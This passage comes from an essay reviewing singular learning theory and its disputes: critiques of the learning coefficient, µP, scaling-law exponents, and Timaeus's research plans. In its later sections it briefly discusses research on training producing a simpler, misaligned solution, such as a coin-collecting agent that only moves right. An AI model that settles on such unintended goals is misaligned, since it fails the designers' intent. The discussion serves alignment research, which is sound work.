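The multiplicity m does differ, at 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant function, so the free energy formula gives x⁴ a free energy that is lower by 4 log log n. At n = 10,000, x⁴ therefore has about 7,200 times the posterior weight, ignoring constant factors. Skalse was right about the direction of the bias but misidentified its cause.

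The example works as he intended with a small change to the coefficients, making them θ₁, θ₂², θ₃³, θ₄⁴ and θ₅⁵. λ is then about 1.14 for x⁴ and 1.54 for the constant. As in Lau and colleagues' model with an identity function and a lookup table, the designer can give almost any function a low λ.

Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam replied that the theory does account for the map from parameters to distributions, because λ is defined by that map, the true distribution and the prior. He added that the expected error of λ/n is a real result about generalisation. It describes the average case, while the VC dimension, the classical measure of complexity, describes the worst case. He thought deep learning researchers want answers to other questions, such as how networks trained by gradient descent perform on limited data.

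Forré is right about the definition, but this does not answer Skalse's main question. The theory gives the error for any λ but does not explain why λ should be low for the tasks people care about.

Murfet separated two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, and he thinks the theory comes close to answering it. The remaining doubts concern the use of large-n formulas, the difference between Bayesian error and ordinary test error, and the variance condition. The second question is why neural networks, among all such models, generalise well on real data. Murfet said the theory is far from answering this, but reduces it to the question of why networks have a low λ on natural datasets. Skalse agreed that his criticism concerned the second question and that the reduction is not trivial. Murfet accepted that some introductions to the theory had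 blurred the two questions.

Other commenters argued that the polynomial is unlike a neural network because its symmetries are the same at every parameter setting, which is consistent with the tie in λ. In a network, a simpler target leaves more units unused, which lowers λ. Skalse agreed that the example was pathological and that low λ is almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks. But explaining generalisation also requires assuming that small networks describe real data well.

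Skalse's own explanation has a similar gap. He argues that randomly chosen parameters produce a function of complexity C with probability roughly 2^(−C), so a network that fits the data is probably simple. One commenter pointed out that this probability is only an upper bound, and that it holds for any model with a short description, including polynomials that generalise badly. Neither account yet explains what is special about neural networks. The covering-number theorem does not explain this either, since it also takes λ as given.

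### Experiments that could settle the disagreements

Modular addition is a good test of the first two objections because both descriptions apply to the same network. Researchers could choose a small prime and construct exact solutions at several widths. The rank of the map from weights to outputs would then give λ, provided the rank is constant near each solution. This needs checking because Cullen and colleagues warn that trained solutions may break the assumptions behind their formula, which would lower λ.

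The next step would be to sample the posterior while varying the noise by several orders of magnitude. If singular learning theory describes the network, the LLC estimate should level off at the calculated λ and match the heat capacity. If the mean-field account is better, the estimate should keep changing with the noise, most sharply near the predicted transitions, and the weights of individual units should follow the predicted mixture.

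Murfet and Vaintrob could both be right, at different sample sizes. The most informative experiment would then measure how the sample size needed for the estimate to level off changes with network width. The formula could be accurate for practical networks, as Murfet hopes, if that sample size grows slowly, but if it grows exponentially, Vaintrob is right that practical training never reaches the range where the formula applies.

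Testing Skalse's objection requires a different experiment, because even a perfectly accurate estimate of λ would not answer it. One could estimate λ for natural tasks and for shuffled versions of them, in both neural networks and polynomial models of similar size. The theory's account of generalisation would gain support if λ were lower for the natural tasks than for the shuffled ones in networks but not in polynomial models, and if λ predicted test error on small datasets. Researchers would still have to explain why the natural tasks have a low λ.

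## What practical training would require the theory to predict

Before a large training run, engineers want to know what loss the model will reach, which learning rate to use, when particular abilities will appear, how far they can compress the trained model and how it will behave on new data. A learning coefficient measured after training comes too late to help with most of these questions. To be useful for planning, the theory would have to predict the answers from what engineers know beforehand, such as the architecture, the data and the results of small runs.

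### Criteria for a predictive theory

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is emerging, which they call "learning mechanics" by analogy with physics. They want it to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. By "fundamental" they mean that it starts from a description of how networks train, and by "predictive" that simple, repeatable measurements support its claims. A useful theory would, among other things, reduce the tuning of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and batch size), improve tools for designing datasets and give safety work a firmer basis.

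Singular learning theory is mathematical, but it starts from a Bayesian posterior rather than gradient descent, so it does not yet meet the first criterion. Simon and colleagues still regard its researchers as pursuing the same goal with different tools, and expect both sides to gain from sharing those tools. One of their open questions is whether deep learning minimises some measure of complexity. They suggest Kolmogorov complexity, circuit complexity and weight norm as candidates, but do not mention λ.

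A forum post, *Quick Paper Review*, is more sceptical. It says learning mechanics has mostly explained results people already knew, with maximal update parametrization (µP) as the notable exception.

### Carrying hyperparameters from narrow networks to wide ones

µP lets engineers tune hyperparameters on a narrow network and reuse them on a wide one. Take a network with one hidden layer of N units, whose output is the weighted sum of the units' outputs times a scale factor. If the factor is 1/√N and the learning rate is fixed, each output weight has a gradient of order 1/√N and moves by about that much per step. The N small changes still add up to a change of order 1 in the output. But with 10,000 units each weight moves only a tenth as far as with 100, so very wide networks hardly change their hidden features. µP instead uses a factor of 1/N and, for plain gradient descent, a learning rate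 proportional to N. Each weight then moves by an amount of order 1 at any width, and so does the output. In deeper networks, µP gives each layer's settings their own powers of the width for the same reason.

In tests on transformers of different widths, the best learning rate fell as width grew under the standard parametrization but stayed nearly constant under µP. The theory behind µP describes infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues say it does not fully explain why µP works so well at practical widths. *Quick Paper Review* adds that rules like µP can also be found by experiment or from toy models, and that engineers report little use for academic learning mechanics in large language models. In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, the same author gives the field more credit and describes µP as perhaps its clearest application.

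µP is a good yardstick because it makes a numerical prediction before the expensive run, and the run can prove it wrong. Nobody appears to have published a comparable method for choosing hyperparameters from a learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues found lower LLC estimates at higher learning rates, but that does not tell an engineer which rate to use. The λ of a given solution does not depend on the learning rate at all, so it could guide the choice only together with a theory of which solution each rate leads to.

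Curvature has a more direct link to the learning rate. When a typical network trains by gradient descent on the full dataset with learning rate η, the largest Hessian eigenvalue rises to about 2/η and stays close to it. At η = 0.01, it should settle near 200. This happens because, on a quadratic loss, steps in a direction with curvature above 2/η overshoot by more each time. This is also a numerical prediction, and it doesn't require estimating λ.

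### Final loss and scaling laws

Within one family of architectures, test loss falls as a power law in compute, dataset size and parameter count. Engineers can fit this curve to small runs and extrapolate it to forecast the loss of larger ones without knowing why the law holds. A theory would have to predict the exponent from the properties of the data and the architecture. According to Simon and colleagues, no framework can yet do this reliably across realistic settings.

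No published work appears to derive an observed scaling-law exponent from the learning coefficient λ. The formula λ/n, where n is the amount of training data, gives the error above the network's best possible loss. It implies an exponent of exactly 1, meaning that doubling the data halves this error. The formula also describes a single network, while scaling laws compare networks of different sizes.

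One could add a term for the loss that a network with N parameters can never remove. Suppose this term falls as N^(−a) and λ grows as N^b. Leaving out constants, the total is

N^(−a) + N^b/n.

The best network size makes the two terms comparable, so N grows as n^(1/(a+b)) and the loss falls as n^(−a/(a+b)). With a = 1/2, the loss falls as n^(−1/3) if λ grows in proportion to N, as half the parameter count does, and as n^(−1/2) if λ grows as √N, as Watanabe's upper bound does for wide one-input tanh networks with a target of zero.

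The growth of λ with network size could therefore matter a great deal for scaling, but this calculation is not yet a forecast, because nobody has reliable values of b for networks trained on real data. Watanabe's theorems also keep the network fixed while n grows, but in the second case N grows as fast as n. Simon and colleagues expect that a theory of the best use of compute will need limits in which data and network size grow together.

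*Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* (2024) describes a related conflict between the usual statistical bound and the scaling laws. Part of the error in the bound grows with model size, so a larger model should eventually do worse on the same data, whereas under the scaling laws loss keeps falling. Replacing the parameter count with λ postpones the predicted rise in error, but removes it only if λ eventually stops growing with model size.

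A rival theory uses a different effective dimension. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, assume that the data lie on a surface of d dimensions within the much larger space of possible inputs. A network with N parameters can divide this surface into about N pieces, each about N^(−1/d) wide. A linear approximation on each piece has an error proportional to the width squared, and the loss is proportional to the square of that error. The loss therefore falls as

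N^(−4/d).

For d = 40 the exponent is 0.1, and halving the loss takes about 1,000 times as many parameters. Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula on networks trained to copy other networks, so that they could vary d. They measured d and the exponent independently, and the results confirmed the theory. Simon and colleagues count the theory as only one of several candidate explanations for scaling in realistic networks. Nobody has run even this kind of test for λ, measuring the coefficient and the exponent separately and comparing them.

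### When an ability appears

Scaling laws are much less informative about particular abilities. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) says that forecasting performance on any one capability or benchmark is harder, noisier and inherently uncertain. The free energy formula could in principle give the sample size at which a solution with a new ability replaces the old one. The polygon autoencoder is the only trained or sampled network for which anyone has matched this theoretical sample size to an observed one. To predict the change in a language model, one would need to know the losses and learning coefficients of both the old and new solutions before the new one had formed, and how to convert sample size into training steps.

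Other theories have predicted the order and timing of learning in small networks. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) studies networks that learn many separate skills. Each skill consists of deciding whether a particular small group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and some skills come up much more often than others. The researchers used the emergence of the first skill to set one parameter, and the model then predicted the emergence of the later skills in a two-layer network.

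In deep linear networks, no such calibration is necessary. Levine describes the solution for two weight matrices that start small and aligned with the task. A pattern of strength s in the data has a learned strength a that follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ sets the unit of time. Starting from a₀, it reaches half its final value at t = (τ/2s) log(s/a₀ − 1). With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, a pattern of strength 1 takes 3.5 units of time and one of strength 0.5 takes 6.2. The loss falls in steps as the network learns one pattern after another.

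Levine proposes using these steps to connect gradient descent with singular learning theory, and conjectures that a suitable version of the LLC rises as the loss falls. The usual LLC does not apply because each plateau is near a saddle point. Some directions from a saddle point lower the loss, so the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is at most ε above the saddle's does not shrink to zero as ε does. Levine suggests measuring the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, and taking the exponent at which that volume shrinks.

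This candidate fails in the smallest case, a network with one weight in each layer, where the loss is (s − ab)²/2. Near the saddle at the origin, the condition is roughly |ab| ≤ ε/s, which gives an exponent of 1. At the minimum, where ab = s, the exponent is 1/2, so it falls as the network learns. In larger networks too, the exponent cannot exceed 1 at a saddle, because a path from lower to higher loss must cross the band of width 2ε, so the band's volume is at least proportional to ε. The candidate therefore cannot track growing complexity from one plateau to the next, and the conjecture needs a different measure.

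### Compression and behaviour on new data

Researchers have measured a correlation between LLC estimates and quantization in the Pythia models, but they have not published a forecast of how far a model can be compressed. To make one, they would fit this relation on some checkpoints or models, then use it to predict the limit for others before compressing them.

Hoogland describes generalisation to new data from the training distribution as "solved" for Bayesian learners, using quotation marks because the result depends on conditions about large samples. If the distribution changes slightly, the susceptibility gives the first-order correction, and Hoogland hopes that a few higher-order terms might suffice for larger changes. This is not guaranteed, because a series expansion around the training data can fail if the learner comes to favour a different solution.

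Hoogland also reports that a Bayesian version of influence functions predicts the results of retraining on altered data at a level his team believes is state of the art. Such predictions are close to what practitioners need, but the method, like the other susceptibilities, does not use λ.

Large changes in the data are the harder case, because two solutions can agree on all the training examples and differ elsewhere. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the free energy formula to compare a simple, misaligned solution with a more complex one that does what the designers intended. Limited data can favour the simpler solution, so the paper concludes that training data may not be enough to produce the right behaviour even if it specifies that behaviour perfectly. The argument predicts only the direction of the effect, and only if gradient descent behaves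 like the posterior. Nobody has measured λ for both an aligned and a misaligned version of a large model.

Levine poses a small problem that would allow a numerical test. An agent learns by imitation to collect a coin on a one-dimensional track. The coin is at the right-hand end except in a small fraction ε of training episodes, when its position is random. The agent could learn to go to the coin or to move right, and the question is how often gradient descent will produce an agent that just moves right. For linear policies, the input encoding determines the answer. For networks of finite width, the problem is open, even with two hidden units and ε = 0.

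For a Bayesian learner, the free energy formula predicts when the posterior switches to the intended policy. If going to the coin has a λ 5 higher than moving right, and moving right adds an average loss of 1 nat per random episode, the switch comes at about 54,500 episodes when ε is 0.001, and sooner when ε is larger. Researchers could calculate or estimate the real values for this task and check whether trained networks switch at similar points. Even a correct forecast would only identify the likely solution, and as Levine notes, nothing in the theory makes that the intended one.

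### What the researchers plan to do next

Much of the work on applying the theory to AI safety has come from Timaeus, a research organisation several of whose staff co-wrote the LLC papers. *Timaeus in 2024*, its annual review, set the goal of developing techniques that could affect the safety of current and near-future frontier models. Timaeus's agenda links four kinds of structure: patterns in the training data, the geometry of the loss, the course of training and the algorithms inside the finished model.

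Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect progress soon in two directions. The first, "learning to read", means giving interpretability a mathematical foundation, so that researchers can infer a network's internal structure and relate it to how the network generalises. The second, "learning to write", is patterning. They describe reinforcement learning as a further challenge because an agent's actions affect the data it learns from, so the examples are no longer independent draws from a fixed distribution.

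Hoogland openly calls the working method an approximation. Researchers model training as Bayesian learning, derive predictions and then test them on networks trained by gradient descent. The plan for interpretability relies on the hypothesis that the geometry of the loss reflects the algorithms a network has learned. Levine proposes a precise test of one version of this hypothesis. For networks that do modular addition with a squaring activation, some exact solutions give each active hidden unit a single frequency, which makes the algorithm easy to read. The test is to prove or disprove that, near such a solution, all the exact solutions with the lowest LLC have this form. The first informative case is addition modulo 5 with nine hidden units.

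These plans come closest to Simon and colleagues' wish for predictive tools to design datasets, and they do not include forecasting final loss or choosing learning rates. The fairest test of the programme is therefore whether it can predict the effects of changing the data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer the objection that trial and error may be enough by pointing to steam engines, which worked before anyone understood thermodynamics but caused fatal accidents as engineers raised the pressure. The comparison supports developing some theory of deep learning, but not singular learning theory in particular.

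The programme now has far more money. In 2026 Timaeus merged with Resolution, a new organisation that combines theory with automated alignment research and was called Sequent for its first two weeks (*Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). Resolution raised $160 million in its first couple of months and had nearly 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.
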